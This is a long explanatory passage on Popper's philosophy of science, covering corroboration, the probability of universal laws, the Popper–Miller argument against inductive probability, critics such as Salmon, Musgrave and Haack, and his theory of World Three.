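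The argument proves that high probability cannot be the only aim of science, but not that scientists should be indifferent to it. An investor who accepts some risk for a higher return still prefers the safer of two investments with the same return, and a scientist could likewise want theories that are both informative and probably true.

The argument also covers only pairs of theories in which one implies the other. Evidence can make the bolder of two rival theories more probable, so someone who seeks probable theories need not always choose the safer one. Suppose a precise theory starts with a probability of 0.1 and a vaguer rival with 0.3. The precise theory implies a particular result, which has a probability of only 0.1 if the vaguer theory is true. If the result occurs, the odds between them become 0.1 × 1 to 0.3 × 0.1, so the precise theory is more than three times as probable.

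### A measure of corroboration

Popper argued separately that how strongly evidence supports a statement is different from how probable the statement is. Suppose someone throws a fair die and reports only that the number is even. This raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The report therefore supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable. If support were the same as probability, the report would support "not six" more than "six", even though it counts against "not six".

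Popper accused Carnap of this confusion, since Carnap called a hypothesis confirmed when evidence raised its probability, but identified its degree of confirmation with the probability itself. Popper was right about the ambiguity. In the 1962 second edition of his book on probability, Carnap distinguished how probable a hypothesis is from how much the evidence has raised its probability. Most Bayesians, who treat learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence, now make the same distinction. One simple Bayesian measure of support is the change in probability, p(h|e) − p(h), where p(h|e) is the probability of the hypothesis h given the evidence e. For the die, it is +1/6 for "six" and −1/6 for "not six".

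Popper proposed several measures of his own. The simplest that met all his requirements is:

C(h,e) = [p(e|h) − p(e)] / [p(e|h) − p(e and h) + p(e)]

The numerator is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, minus its probability without that assumption. For example, if h has a probability of 0.1 and implies e, then p(e|h) = 1 and p(e and h) = 0.1. If e is a surprising result, with a probability of 0.2, then C is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. If e was likely anyway, with a probability of 0.9, then C is only 0.1/1.8, or about 0.06.

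| | Surprising result | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of e | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability of h before the test | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of h after the test | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Corroboration of h | 0.73 | 0.06 |

The measure is −1 if e contradicts h and 0 if e has no bearing on h. The highest value a hypothesis can reach is 1 − p(h), which Popper used as a measure of its content. This maximum is 0.9 in the example and 0 for a tautology, so a hypothesis with little content cannot be highly corroborated.

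Popper cared more about these features than about the formula, and did not expect scientists to calculate with it except in simple statistical cases. One obstacle is that the probabilities depend on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a square has sides of up to 2 metres. If every length is equally probable, the chance that the side is under 1 metre is 1/2. If every area up to 4 square metres is equally probable, the chance is 1/4. Popper used a similar example about measuring lengths to argue that logic alone cannot determine the probabilities. He thought that scientists could still use the measure to rank theories, for instance by placing Einstein's theory of gravitation above Newton's.

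His view that repeated tests count for less causes more trouble. The formula has this result only if p(e) rises as the tests go on, so that the hundredth black raven is less surprising than the first. But in his argument about the probability of laws, Popper denied that observed cases logically make the next one more probable. He could answer that scientists at some point decide, in the way he describes elsewhere, to take the regularity for granted as background knowledge, and that another black raven is then no surprise. But he would still have to explain why they should decide this after a hundred tests and not before the first. The natural answer is that a hundred successes gave them a reason to, which Popper could not accept because it is inductive.

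Popper also thought that his measure of corroboration could reflect the weight of evidence, while a theory of probability as rational belief could not. Before anyone tosses a penny, the probability that it will land heads on a given future toss is 1/2. After a million tosses that yield 500,000 heads, give or take 20, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2, as though the evidence were irrelevant. On Popper's account, the evidence strongly corroborates the hypothesis that the penny is fair.

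Bayesians can explain this too, by looking at more than one toss. If they begin by treating every possible bias of the penny as equally probable, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11. After the million tosses, it is very close to 1/1,024, the value for a fair coin. The evidence has greatly changed their expectations about runs of tosses, though not about a single toss.

### Do universal laws have zero probability?

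Popper held that informative theories are improbable. He also argued that in an infinite universe every universal law has a probability of zero, and that no evidence can raise it. The second claim follows from the first, because p(h|e) = p(e|h) × p(h) / p(e), which is zero whenever p(h) is zero.

In one version of the argument, "All ravens are black" amounts to an endless series of statements, each about one place and time. Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.99 and that they are independent, so that the truth of some does not affect the probability of the others. The probability that the first thousand are all true is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. As the number of statements grows, this probability approaches zero, and the same holds for any starting probability below 1.

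Another version does not assume independence. In a group of n ravens, the number of black ones may be anything from 0 to n. If these n + 1 possibilities are equally probable, the probability that all the ravens are black is 1/(n + 1), which also approaches zero as n grows.

Corroboration as Popper understood it is compatible with this conclusion. On the assumptions of the second version, a law that has passed n severe tests has a degree of corroboration of n/(n + 2). After ten tests its corroboration is 0.83, although its probability is still zero. To allow this, Popper had to rebuild the theory of probability. The usual definition of p(e|h) divides by p(h), which is impossible when p(h) is zero, so he wrote axioms that treat conditional probabilities as basic.

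The assumption that cases are independent is a poor premise to use against believers in induction. If cases are independent, nothing we observe ever changes the probability of anything we have not observed, which is what believers in induction deny. Popper answered that any other assumption tacitly assumes a connection between the cases, which would be a claim about the world and not a truth of logic. The philosopher Colin Howson and other critics replied that logic does not require independence either.

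An example with a coin shows that they are right. Suppose a coin has a 0.01 probability of having two heads, and is otherwise fair. Then "This coin will land heads every time, for ever" has a probability of 0.01, even if the tosses never end. Ten heads in a row would raise that probability to about 0.91. This is consistent with the rules of probability. The tosses are not independent for someone who does not know which coin it is, because each head makes it more probable that the coin has two heads.

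The version with equally probable proportions is odd as an argument against induction, because it implies that observed cases do make the next one more probable. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 11/12. In Carnap's systems, too, laws have zero probability in an infinite universe, but he thought that scientists could manage without them even when making predictions, by reasoning directly from past cases to the next. Popper objected that scientists also want to explain the world, and for that they need laws. In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka constructed systems of Carnap's general type in which laws have positive probabilities.

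Popper also argued from the number of rival theories. Infinitely many laws fit any set of data, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. They can all be positive only if they shrink fast enough, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had proposed such a rule in 1921, giving higher probabilities to simpler laws, meaning those with fewer adjustable quantities. Popper objected that the rule is inconsistent, because a law about circles is simpler than one about ellipses but cannot be more probable, since it implies the law about ellipses.

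The rule is easy to repair. If the circles have a probability of 0.3 and the non-circular ellipses 0.2, the law about ellipses in general has a probability of 0.5, so there is no contradiction. Popper considered this division and said that the non-circular law must still be more probable than the circular one, because more possibilities are compatible with it. But this follows only if all the possibilities are equally probable, which Wrinch and Jeffreys denied.

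Popper therefore did not show that laws must have zero probability. His claim that neither logic nor observation requires us to give a law a positive probability is better supported. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.01 to the coin being two-headed before the first toss is making a judgment, and the calculation cannot start without one.

The zero-probability claim also causes problems for Popper's own theory. If every law has a probability of zero, then 1 − p(h) gives them all a content of 1, the same as a contradiction. By this measure, the law about circles no longer has more content than the law about ellipses. Popper noticed this and introduced a "fine structure" of content to restore the difference. Roughly, one law has more content than another if it is less probable in every finite universe above a certain size.

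His measure of corroboration has a similar defect. He thought that adding an irrelevant claim to a theory should lower its degree of corroboration, and he designed the formula to do this. But the formula does so through the term p(e and h), which is zero for every law if Popper is right. "All ravens are black" and "All ravens are black and all swans are blue" therefore have the same score after a successful test on ravens. He could say that nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the part about swans, but the formula does not take this into account.

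### The Popper–Miller argument

In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, which filled less than two pages of *Nature*, Popper and David Miller (1983) published a new argument. They said that such proofs had failed to attract attention since Hume, and that they found this one "pretty". The argument does not depend on zero probabilities. They accepted the Bayesian measure of support, p(h|e) − p(h), and tried to show that none of the support is inductive.

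Suppose that there are two swans, and that someone considers the following combinations possible:

| First swan | Second swan | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.4 |
| White | Not white | 0.1 |
| Not white | White | 0.1 |
| Not white | Not white | 0.4 |

Let h be "Both swans are white" and e be "The first swan is white". Observing e raises the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.8, which looks like a simple case of learning from experience.

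The argument depends on the fact that any hypothesis h is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not-e". If both statements are true, h must be true, because e and not-e cannot both be true. The change in the probability of h equals the sum of the changes in the probabilities of these two statements.

The statement "h or e" follows from e, so learning e raises its probability to 1. In the swan example, "h or e" is equivalent to the statement that the first swan is white, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The statement "h or not-e" means that if the first swan is white, so is the second. It is false only in the second row of the table, so its probability starts at 0.9. It falls to 0.8 once we know that the first swan is white. The two changes add up to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is the change in the probability of h.

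The probability of "h or not-e" falls in nearly every other case too:

1. The statement is false only if e is true and h is false, so its probability is 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e)).
2. Given e, it is true only if h is true, so its probability becomes p(h|e).
3. The difference is a fall of (1 − p(h|e))(1 − p(e)).

This is never negative, and it is zero only if e was already certain or makes h certain. For the swans it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Popper and Miller took "h or not-e" to be the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Since evidence always counts against this part, they concluded that all the positive support is deductive. They called the result "completely devastating" to the inductive interpretation of probability.

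Richard Jeffrey, I. J. Good and Isaac Levi published replies in the same journal the following year. Nobody disputes the algebra, but most critics have rejected the claim that "h or not-e" is what goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains why. Many consequences of h follow neither from e nor from "h or not-e", but only from the two together. For someone who has seen that the first swan is white, the most important consequence of "Both swans are white" is that the second is white. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, but it does not follow from "If the first swan is white, so is the second", which would also be true if neither swan were white. The part that was supposed to contain everything beyond the evidence therefore leaves out the prediction, and the evidence raises the prediction's probability from 0.5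 to 0.8.

The statement "h or not-e" loses probability simply because part of its initial probability came from the cases in which the first swan is not white, and the observation has eliminated those cases.

Other critics questioned whether the support for "h or e" is purely deductive. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, compared two cases with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. The evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first case and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6 in the second. The probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2 in both, but the probability of "h or e" rises by 0.3 in the first and only 0.1 in the second. Logic alone cannot explain this difference, because the logical relations are the same. Eells argued that deductive support is all or nothing, whereas the gain in probability is a matter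 of degree and depends on the starting probability.

*Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989) also criticises this part of the argument. If the gain of "h or e" measures deductive support for h, then almost any evidence deductively supports any hypothesis, including a contradiction and a hypothesis that the evidence refutes.

According to Intellectual Mathematics, Popper and Miller granted in 1987 that their critics were right about the consequences that "h or not-e" leaves out. But they replied that the criticism missed the point, because nobody had found evidence that raised the probability of a statement deductively independent of it. They counted two statements as deductively independent only if they share no consequences except tautologies.

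This is a very strict standard. "The first swan is white" and "The second swan is white" both imply "At least one of the swans is white", so they fail it, although neither implies the other. Two statements meet it only if one must be true whenever the other is false. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* argues that confining induction to such cases is untenable. That restriction excludes the inference from one swan to the next, which is the kind Hume was asking about.

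Popper and Miller also challenged their critics to give a better account of what goes beyond the evidence, and Alberto Mura and Andrew Elby later tried to. The challenge was reasonable, but their argument depends on "h or not-e" being the right account, and the lack of a better one would not make it right.

The algebra shows that the table already contained the expectation that the second swan would resemble the first before any Bayesian learning took place, a point Popper could have used. "White, white" was four times as probable as "white, not white" before anyone looked at the swans, and it was still four times as probable after the first swan turned out to be white. The observation removed the two rows it contradicted and left the ratio between the other two unchanged. Someone who began with 0.25 in every row would, after seeing the same white swan, still give the second an even chance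 of being white.

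## Knowledge without belief

Most Bayesians would interpret the probabilities in the swan example as degrees of belief. On this view, someone who gives "Both swans are white" a probability of 0.4 would consider 40p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. Popper objected to using these figures to defend induction, but he also thought that what people believe, and how firmly, was a question for psychologists. He wanted a theory of knowledge that did without belief.

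### Ideas and convictions

Popper distinguished how someone comes up with a theory from how scientists test it. He held that there is no logical method for having new ideas, and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is not evidence for the ring structure, but the structure implies that replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with chlorine will give the same compound, and chemists could check that without knowing anything about Kekulé.

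Popper rejected psychologism, the view that experiences such as conviction can justify a statement, for theories as well as for observation reports. He argued that science has no reason to accept a statement because "K. R. P. is utterly convinced of its truth". Psychologists could test a report of that conviction as a hypothesis, but it would imply nothing about, say, the planets.

Popper took his standard of objectivity from Kant, who called a justification objective if anyone who can reason can test and understand it. Popper thought that nobody could ever fully justify a scientific theory, so he kept only the testing and called a statement objective if different people can test it. Between 1921 and 1926 the American physicist Dayton Miller repeated Michelson's ether experiment on Mount Wilson in California and got a positive result, although he had earlier reproduced the negative one. Later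 tests were negative again, and physicists attributed his result to unknown errors without needing to ask how sure he was.

### Objective science and "our knowledge"

Popper contrasted objective science with what he called "our knowledge", which he described, admittedly vaguely, as a system of dispositions that may come with feelings of belief. Carnap had asked how someone who has had an experience can justify describing it in a certain way, whereas Popper asked how scientists can test a statement by its consequences. Popper granted that people become aware of facts only by observation. He also granted that it is not wrong to call science an instrument for predicting experiences, but he thought this about as helpful as saying that the purpose of an oil derrick is to give us the sight and smell of oil.

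In his later work Popper used the word "knowledge" in two senses. *Popper's epistemology and world three* (Irzik, 1995) quotes passages in which he describes subjective knowledge as a state of mind or a disposition to behave in a certain way, and objective knowledge as consisting of "problems, theories, and arguments as such", which he assigned to World Three. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) illustrated the difference with two ways of describing a belief. If we call a belief unshakeable, we are describing someone's state of mind. If we call it true, we are also talking about what the person believes, which could be true even if nobody believed it.

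Philosophers have often defined knowledge as justified true belief. By this definition, a traveller knows that the last train leaves at 23.40 if she believes it, it is true, and she has a good reason to believe it, such as having read the timetable. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that these conditions are not sufficient. Popper disagreed more radically, since he thought none of them was necessary for the kind of knowledge that interested him. David Miller, his collaborator on the argument about inductive probability, concluded in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007) that human knowledge is for the most part "unjustified untrue unbelief".

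| | What it applies to | Belief | Justification | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | A person's state of mind | Required | Required | Required |
| Degrees of belief | How sure a person is | A matter of degree | The degrees must be consistent and respond to evidence | Not required |
| Objective knowledge | Stated theories, problems and arguments | Not required | Impossible, but others must be able to criticise the theory | The aim, but not required |

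Newton's mechanics is a good example for Popper. Physicists no longer believe that it is exactly true, yet it would be odd to leave it out of an account of scientific knowledge. Defenders of the traditional definition can answer that physicists know a slightly different claim, that Newton's equations are very accurate for slow bodies in weak gravity. This claim is true, and physicists believe it and have excellent evidence for it.

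Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge", which, as Susan Haack points out, may refer to the state of knowing something or to the content that someone knows. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief is about the state, so Popper could study the content without disputing that definition. But he also thought that the state was irrelevant to the content, and this is a substantial claim that needs an argument.

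### Testing the argument

Popper's reasons for leaving belief out come to something like this:

1. The theory of knowledge is about the merits of statements, such as whether they are testable and whether accepted reports contradict them.
2. How someone came to think of a statement has no bearing on its merits.
3. How strongly someone believes it has no bearing on them either.
4. A statement belongs to science only if other people can test it.
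5. The theory of knowledge can therefore ignore belief.

The opening premise is a choice of what to study, which Popper defended in his 1959 preface by arguing that scientific knowledge is common-sense knowledge "writ large". Philosophers had asked when a belief is reasonable, and he proposed to ask instead when scientists have reasons to accept or reject a theory. Anyone can study the detailed records of the debates over Newton's and Einstein's theories. This is a sensible way to investigate physics, but it is less obviously a way to investigate how the traveller knows when her train leaves, since there is no such debate about that.

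The claim about origins is right about Kekulé's dream but less plausible for reports of particular facts. Suppose two people say the combination of a safe is 4–19–33. One watched the owner open it and the other is guessing. Popper would tell us to try the combination. But if the lock jams after one wrong attempt, we can reasonably find out first how each of them arrived at the number. Popper himself made history relevant when he said that evidence corroborates a theory only if it comes from sincere attempts to refute it.

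Conviction raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a hospital's records show that a radiologist is right 95 per cent of the time when she says she is certain that a scan shows a tumour, and 70 per cent of the time when she says she is fairly sure. Her colleagues then learn something about the patient from how sure she is. Popper could reply that her confidence is informative only because of the records, and that her reliability is a hypothesis that others can test. That is correct, and it explains why K. R. P.'s conviction counts for nothing without a record behind it. But when there is such a record, the strength of a conviction can be relevant, contrary to Popper's claim that it is "quite irrelevant". To apply last year's records to today's scan, her colleagues also have to assume that she is still as reliable as she was, which is the kind of inference he rejected.

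Bayesian rules are about how a person's degrees of belief should change, and they do not require anyone to treat conviction as evidence. One scientist might start by giving a hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and another by giving it 0.9. They then observe three independent results, each ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each scientist's odds rise by a factor of 1,000, so their probabilities become about 0.991 and 0.9999. They now nearly agree, though neither has deferred to the other's feelings. This depends on their agreeing about how probable the results were on each assumption, and on neither having started at zero. Popper was right that one person's degree of belief gives nobody else a reason to accept a statement, but that does not make the study of how such degrees should change a branch of psychology.

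The strongest part of the argument is the requirement that others be able to test scientific statements. It excludes private certainty from the evidence for a theory, as Popper intended. But the conclusion goes further than the premises. Even if a scientist's belief never supports a theory, we may still want to ask whether the theory's record supports the belief. Popper could leave that question to others so long as he was only comparing theories, but it is harder to avoid for anyone who has to act.

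### The stairs and the tower

A visitor at the top of a tower who wants to get down to the street should clearly take the stairs rather than leap. The obvious explanation is that she has good reason to believe she would fall if she leapt. But on Popper's account, the law that unsupported bodies fall has only passed its tests so far, and a report of past tests implies nothing about the future.

Suppose it is noon, and someone proposes a rival law on which unsupported bodies fall until noon today and float gently down after that. The rival has passed every test that the ordinary law has passed. Popper would reject it as *ad hoc*, since it adds an unexplained change at noon only to allow the leap. This is a good reason for physicists to ignore it. But the visitor wants to know which law will be true in the next few seconds, and nobody has yet tested either law on those seconds.

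In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) turned this kind of problem into a dilemma, which he had first put to Popper's followers at a London conference in 1965. If corroboration is a reason to trust a theory's predictions, then Popper lets past success guide expectations about the future, which is induction. If corroboration is only a report on the past, it gives the visitor no reason to prefer one prediction to another. Salmon thought that Popper had given no rational basis at all for the choice, not just that he had failed to offer certainty.

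Popper's answer, which Salmon quotes, distinguished relying on a theory from preferring it. Popper held that we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that it is true. But we have to choose, and he said we should prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action, since it has done best in critical discussion and he knew of nothing more rational than such discussion. Salmon replied that one could defend Chinese fortune cookies in the same way, because if no method of prediction has any rational support, none is more or less rational than reading fortune cookies.

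John Watkins offered a slightly different defence. He said that an agent who has to choose between two theories that are otherwise equally useful to her should take the better corroborated one, because she has nothing else to go on. Salmon pointed out that she could also toss a coin, or count the letters in each theory and choose the shorter. Watkins must have meant that she has no other *rational* basis for choosing, but that assumes what he had to show.

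Popper also suggested looking at the proposed action rather than the theory behind it. A rational person wants a plan to survive criticism, and critics will use the best-tested theories to attack it, so the plan to leap will not last long. He then asked why critics should use, for example, modern medicine rather than phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. He answered that they should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood criticism. As Salmon saw, this raises the same problem for the methods, because he was asking why having withstood criticism in the past should matter to someone about to act.

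Salmon conceded to Popper and Watkins that a statement that a theory is well corroborated does not itself predict anything. A "No smoking" sign doesn't predict anything either, but it may well affect what happens in the room. Similarly, the rule "Act on the best-corroborated theory" predicts nothing, but people who follow it take all their practical predictions from the theories it selects. Popper needed to defend that rule, and Salmon was right that he had not done so. Believers in induction need to defend a similar rule, and Hume's argument is just as much a problem for theirs.

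Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence came from his realism. Popper had written that a realist who believes in an external world must believe in regularities, which looks like a version of the principle that nature is uniform. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a defence of Popper, answers that realism is another conjecture, which we keep as long as it withstands criticism. This describes Popper's position fairly but does not help the visitor. The law that bodies float after noon also describes a regularity, so she can be sure that the world is regular and still not know what to do.

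In his 1974 paper "Popper on Demarcation and Induction", Lakatos asked Popper to adopt, as a conjecture, the inductive principle that better-corroborated theories are, on the whole, closer to the truth. Without it, Lakatos argued, the rules of method are only the rules of a game, and we learn nothing about the world by winning. Popper declined to adopt the principle in his method, although in his reply he admitted that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his assumption that the world is in some respects similar to its scientific description. Lakatos's principle would at least connect the tests with the visitor's decision. It could not be justified, but Popper's own standards do not require a conjecture to be justified.

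### Miller and Musgrave

Popper objected in 1945 that argument and experience cannot justify the view that we should accept only what they justify. David Miller concludes from this that justification has no part in rationality at all. He compares the desire for it to an addiction, which grows as people try to satisfy it. In his view, a rational person may adopt any proposal without a reason, but must drop it if it does not survive serious criticism.

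In his book *Critical Rationalism* (1994), Miller applied this to action. Someone who has to act needs a correct prediction, and justifying a prediction does not make it any more correct. This is true, but the person has to choose before finding out which prediction is correct. Salmon mentions the scientists who built the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. They had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction before deciding whether to start it.

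Miller offers a modest way of learning from experience. If we accept a report that contradicts one theory and not another, we should not prefer the first theory to the second as far as truth is concerned. This works for theories that have failed a test, but it cannot help the visitor choose between the two laws of falling, because no report from before noon contradicts either. Miller could say that she is free to conjecture that she will fall, and that no criticism of this conjecture has succeeded, but someone who conjectures that she will float could say the same.

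Alan Musgrave thinks that Popper could have given a better answer. Musgrave, in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction*, says that Hume's argument has two premises, that induction is invalid and that it is reasonable to believe only what we can justify. Popper accepted the first, and Musgrave thinks he should be read as denying the second. Musgrave distinguishes a reason for a statement from a reason for believing it, as he does with perception. The tests that the ordinary law of falling has passed do not show that it is true, or even probable, but they make it reasonable to believe the law and so to take the stairs.

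In a profile by the University of Otago, Musgrave says that failing to refute a view shows that "it is rational to accept it, for the time being anyway". On this account, people long ago could reasonably believe that the Earth was flat, but people today cannot. We usually judge our predecessors this way too, calling a belief reasonable if it was based on a sensible use of the evidence they had, even if it was false.

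It is difficult to say what sort of reason this is. *reasons for believing vs thing* (2005) observes that people may have moral or prudential reasons for a belief that have nothing to do with its truth. For example, a patient might recover faster if she believes that she will recover. Musgrave needs a reason that has more to do with truth, but then he faces a new form of Salmon's dilemma. If surviving criticism is a sign that a theory is true, he has accepted a kind of induction. If it is no sign of truth, it is hard to see why it makes belief reasonable.

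Musgrave can say that he has adopted a principle about when belief is reasonable, not inferred the truth of a theory from evidence. He admits that his defence of the principle is circular, but adds that any general theory of reasonable belief has the same problem. Miller objects that Popper gave up the older rationalism to escape just this kind of predicament. That may be right, but Musgrave's principle gives the visitor a reason to take the stairs, which Miller's refusal does not provide. However, Musgrave lets past tests guide beliefs about the future, which many philosophers would call induction even if he does not.

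### Haack's case for the knowing subject

Popper was a fallibilist, meaning that he thought any of our beliefs might be mistaken. Susan Haack (1979) objects in *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject* that this is a claim about people's liability to error. The statement that 17 × 24 = 408 could not have been false, yet anyone may get the multiplication wrong. The claim that our arithmetic is fallible is therefore about us, and it cannot be made within a theory of knowledge that leaves people out.

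Migotti (2018) explains in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism* that Haack also pointed to Popper's rules of method, which, unlike his logical criterion, are addressed to scientists. Since Popper gave the rules priority when the two conflicted, Haack concluded that his own theory of knowledge requires a knowing subject.

Miller answers that shoes are objective even though people make and repair them. People likewise make and criticise theories, but we can study the theories, and the methods for testing them, without studying anyone's thoughts. This is a good defence of studying theories but a weaker reply to the point about error. A false theory in an unread book is not anyone's mistake, and describing a mistake seems to require mentioning someone who accepted something false.

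Haack also gave an example of how people find their mistakes. She once assumed that the logician Dana Scott was a woman, and changed her mind after a lecture. As Migotti reports, she only needed to be more justified in trusting what she had seen there than in her earlier assumption that "Dana" is exclusively a woman's name. She did not need to be infallible. Popper cannot give this natural description of correcting an error, because on his account neither belief had any justification to compare.

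*Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?* (Haack, 2019), written in 1980, examines Popper's claim that studying theories helps us understand the minds that produce them, but studying those minds does not help us understand the theories. Noam Chomsky had inferred from the grammar children master that much of it must be inborn, because they hear too little speech to learn it. Jerome Bruner and colleagues replied that he had counted only what children hear and left out their constant dealings with adults. Haack used the case to argue that we can check conclusions about how people learn by studying them as they learn. She admitted that this is not quite the kind of argument Popper had ruled out, which would go from how people learn to the merits of what they learn.

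Haack's most practical disagreement with Popper was over whether scientists should believe their theories. Popper thought they should treat them only as conjectures. Haack replied that scientists can believe a theory and still be willing to give it up, since people do stop believing things. Some evidence supports Popper's advice, because existing beliefs make it harder to recognise unfavourable results. But a new theory may need a determined advocate to get a hearing. Haack thought that scientists would go on believing their theories whatever philosophers told them, and that the best protection was for different scientists to believe different theories, so that each would notice the faults in the others' work. Whether she or Popper was right depends on how scientists behave, which neither could find out by studying theories alone.

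## World Three: what it contains and how it grows

Popper thought that we can study theories without studying the people who hold them, so he had to say what a theory is if it is not part of anyone's mind. In his 1978 lecture, Popper answered by distinguishing at least three kinds of thing, which he called worlds:

- World One consists of physical things, such as stones, stars, animals and radiation.
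- World Two consists of mental states and processes, such as pains, perceptions, decisions and dreams.
- World Three consists of the products of the human mind, such as languages, stories, scientific theories, symphonies and aeroplanes.

Popper's three worlds are categories, not separate places, and one object may belong to two of them. Michelangelo's sculpture *The Dying Slave* belongs to World One as a block of marble and to World Three as a work of art.

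Popper used "World Three" in a wide sense to include every product of the human mind, even tools and social institutions. In his autobiography, he also described a narrower World Three of problems, theories and critical arguments. The narrower sense matters more for his account of science because theories can be false, unlike tools and institutions.

### Embodiment

*Hamlet* is distinct from a printed volume of Shakespeare, since someone could burn the volume without destroying the play. Popper called the volume an embodiment of the play, meaning a physical thing that realises it. Two editions of the Bible that contain the same sentences embody the same book, even if they look quite different.

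Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is embodied in things such as the composer's manuscript, printed scores, performances, recordings, and memory traces in the brains of musicians who know it. A historian who writes about the influence of the American Constitution is discussing what it lays down, not the sheets of parchment in Washington. Likewise, Newton's theory of gravitation is not any particular copy of the book in which he published it.

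Popper thought that even a lost book belongs to World Three, because it may go on influencing people, and scholars search for it. A book that nobody has read may also contain knowledge, since someone could read and understand it. In his notes on *Objective Knowledge*, the mathematician Ulf Persson (2012) asks whether all knowledge would then already exist in the library that Jorge Luis Borges imagined, whose books contain every possible combination of letters. Popper could answer that nobody's mind produced those books. He could also point out that the library contains every statement and its denial, so visitors would still have to find out which to accept.

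### Thought processes and thought contents

Leonardo da Vinci often thought that someone could build a machine that flies like a bird. Each time, the thought was a separate event in World Two, with its own date and duration. All these events had the same content, that such a machine is possible.

Popper gave another example to show that a content is more than a feature that several thoughts share. Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905, and later that year he found that it implied the result physicists now write as E = mc². The result followed from the theory before Einstein had thought of it, so the theory's content included more than had gone through his mind when he wrote the first paper.

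Popper (1966), in a lecture reprinted in *Objective Knowledge*, concluded that nobody ever fully understands a theory, because it has infinitely many consequences, many of them about situations no one has imagined. He thought even Erwin Schrödinger might not have fully understood his own equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, until Max Born interpreted it in terms of probabilities.

Popper described content as what a translator tries to preserve, so "Alle Raben sind schwarz" and "All ravens are black" have the same content. He also suggested taking the content of a theory to be the set of its logical consequences. These descriptions do not quite agree. "All ravens are black" has the same consequences as "Nothing that is not black is a raven", but a translator who replaced one with the other would be translating too freely. The set of consequences is more useful for Popper's account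 of testing, because these two sentences have the same potential falsifiers, but the translator's standard works better for a question or a poem.

### Truth, contradiction and criticism

Popper held that thought processes can cause one another but cannot contradict or follow from one another. Those logical relations hold between the contents of thoughts. Suppose a chemist thinks on Monday that lead melts at 335°C and on Tuesday that it melts at 327°C. The first thought may have helped cause the second, but their contents contradict each other, so at least one is false. Similarly, when we say that Faraday influenced Maxwell, we mean that reading Faraday's papers affected Maxwell's thinking, but the contradiction between Einstein's theory and Newton's is a relation between the contents of the theories, not an event in anyone's mind.

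Popper considered an objection about mental images. Someone remembering a portrait may picture only the head and shoulders one day and the whole figure the next. These images seem incompatible, although both are mental. He thought the objection valid, and accepted that a thought process has a content as the thinker has grasped it. But he distinguished this from the logical content, which the thinker may get wrong. For example, a student may think that, in Newton's theory, doubling the distance between two bodies halves the force between them, when it reduces the force to a quarter. Another reader can correct her by pointing to what the theory implies.

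Although Popper usually kept logic and psychology apart, he also proposed a "principle of transference", that "what is true in logic is true in psychology". He used it to argue that people do not learn by induction, because induction is not valid. Reeder and Langsdorf, in *A phenomenological exploration of Popper's "World 3"*, argue that this principle makes his account of World Three inconsistent. But Popper presented the principle as a daring conjecture about how people think, which is consistent with distinguishing thoughts from their contents. It is a poor conjecture, because people often reason fallaciously, but his account of World Three does not need it.

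In these terms, falsifiability is a relation between contents in World Three. The report of a white raven, not the bird or anyone's experience of seeing it, contradicts "All ravens are black." Accepting the report, however, is something people do at a particular time.

Someone has to state a theory and a report before anyone can compare them. Popper thought that putting a thought into words turns it into an object that we and others can criticise. Until then, it is part of ourselves and hard to criticise. He often found, when he tried to write an idea down, that he had not yet grasped it. Other people may also see what the author has missed. Popper quoted the politician Edmund Burke, who said he had never seen a plan that did not benefit from the comments of people much less able than its leading author.

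Stating an idea makes it more open to criticism, but the difference is one of degree. People can notice a mistake without saying anything aloud, and they can state an idea so vaguely that nobody can find anything wrong with it. But other people cannot test a theory that its author has never stated.

### Problems, theories and new problems

In 1937 Popper was trying to make sense of the "dialectic triad", in which a thesis meets its antithesis and the conflict leads to a synthesis. He interpreted it as a form of trial and error, which Popper later condensed into a schema:

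P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, and TT is a tentative theory meant to solve it. EE is error elimination, the attempt to find and remove mistakes through criticism and testing. P2 is the new problem that emerges. In a fuller version, scientists propose several rival theories for the same problem, and each leads to its own new problem.

The question of what keeps the Sun shining fits the fuller version well. If the Sun were made of burning coal, it would last only about 5,000 years. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Kelvin proposed that the Sun was slowly shrinking and releasing heat as it did so, which could have kept it shining for some tens of millions of years. But in 1907 the chemist Bertram Boltwood used radioactive decay to date some minerals to more than a billion years ago. If the Sun was at least as old as the Earth, it needed another source of energy.

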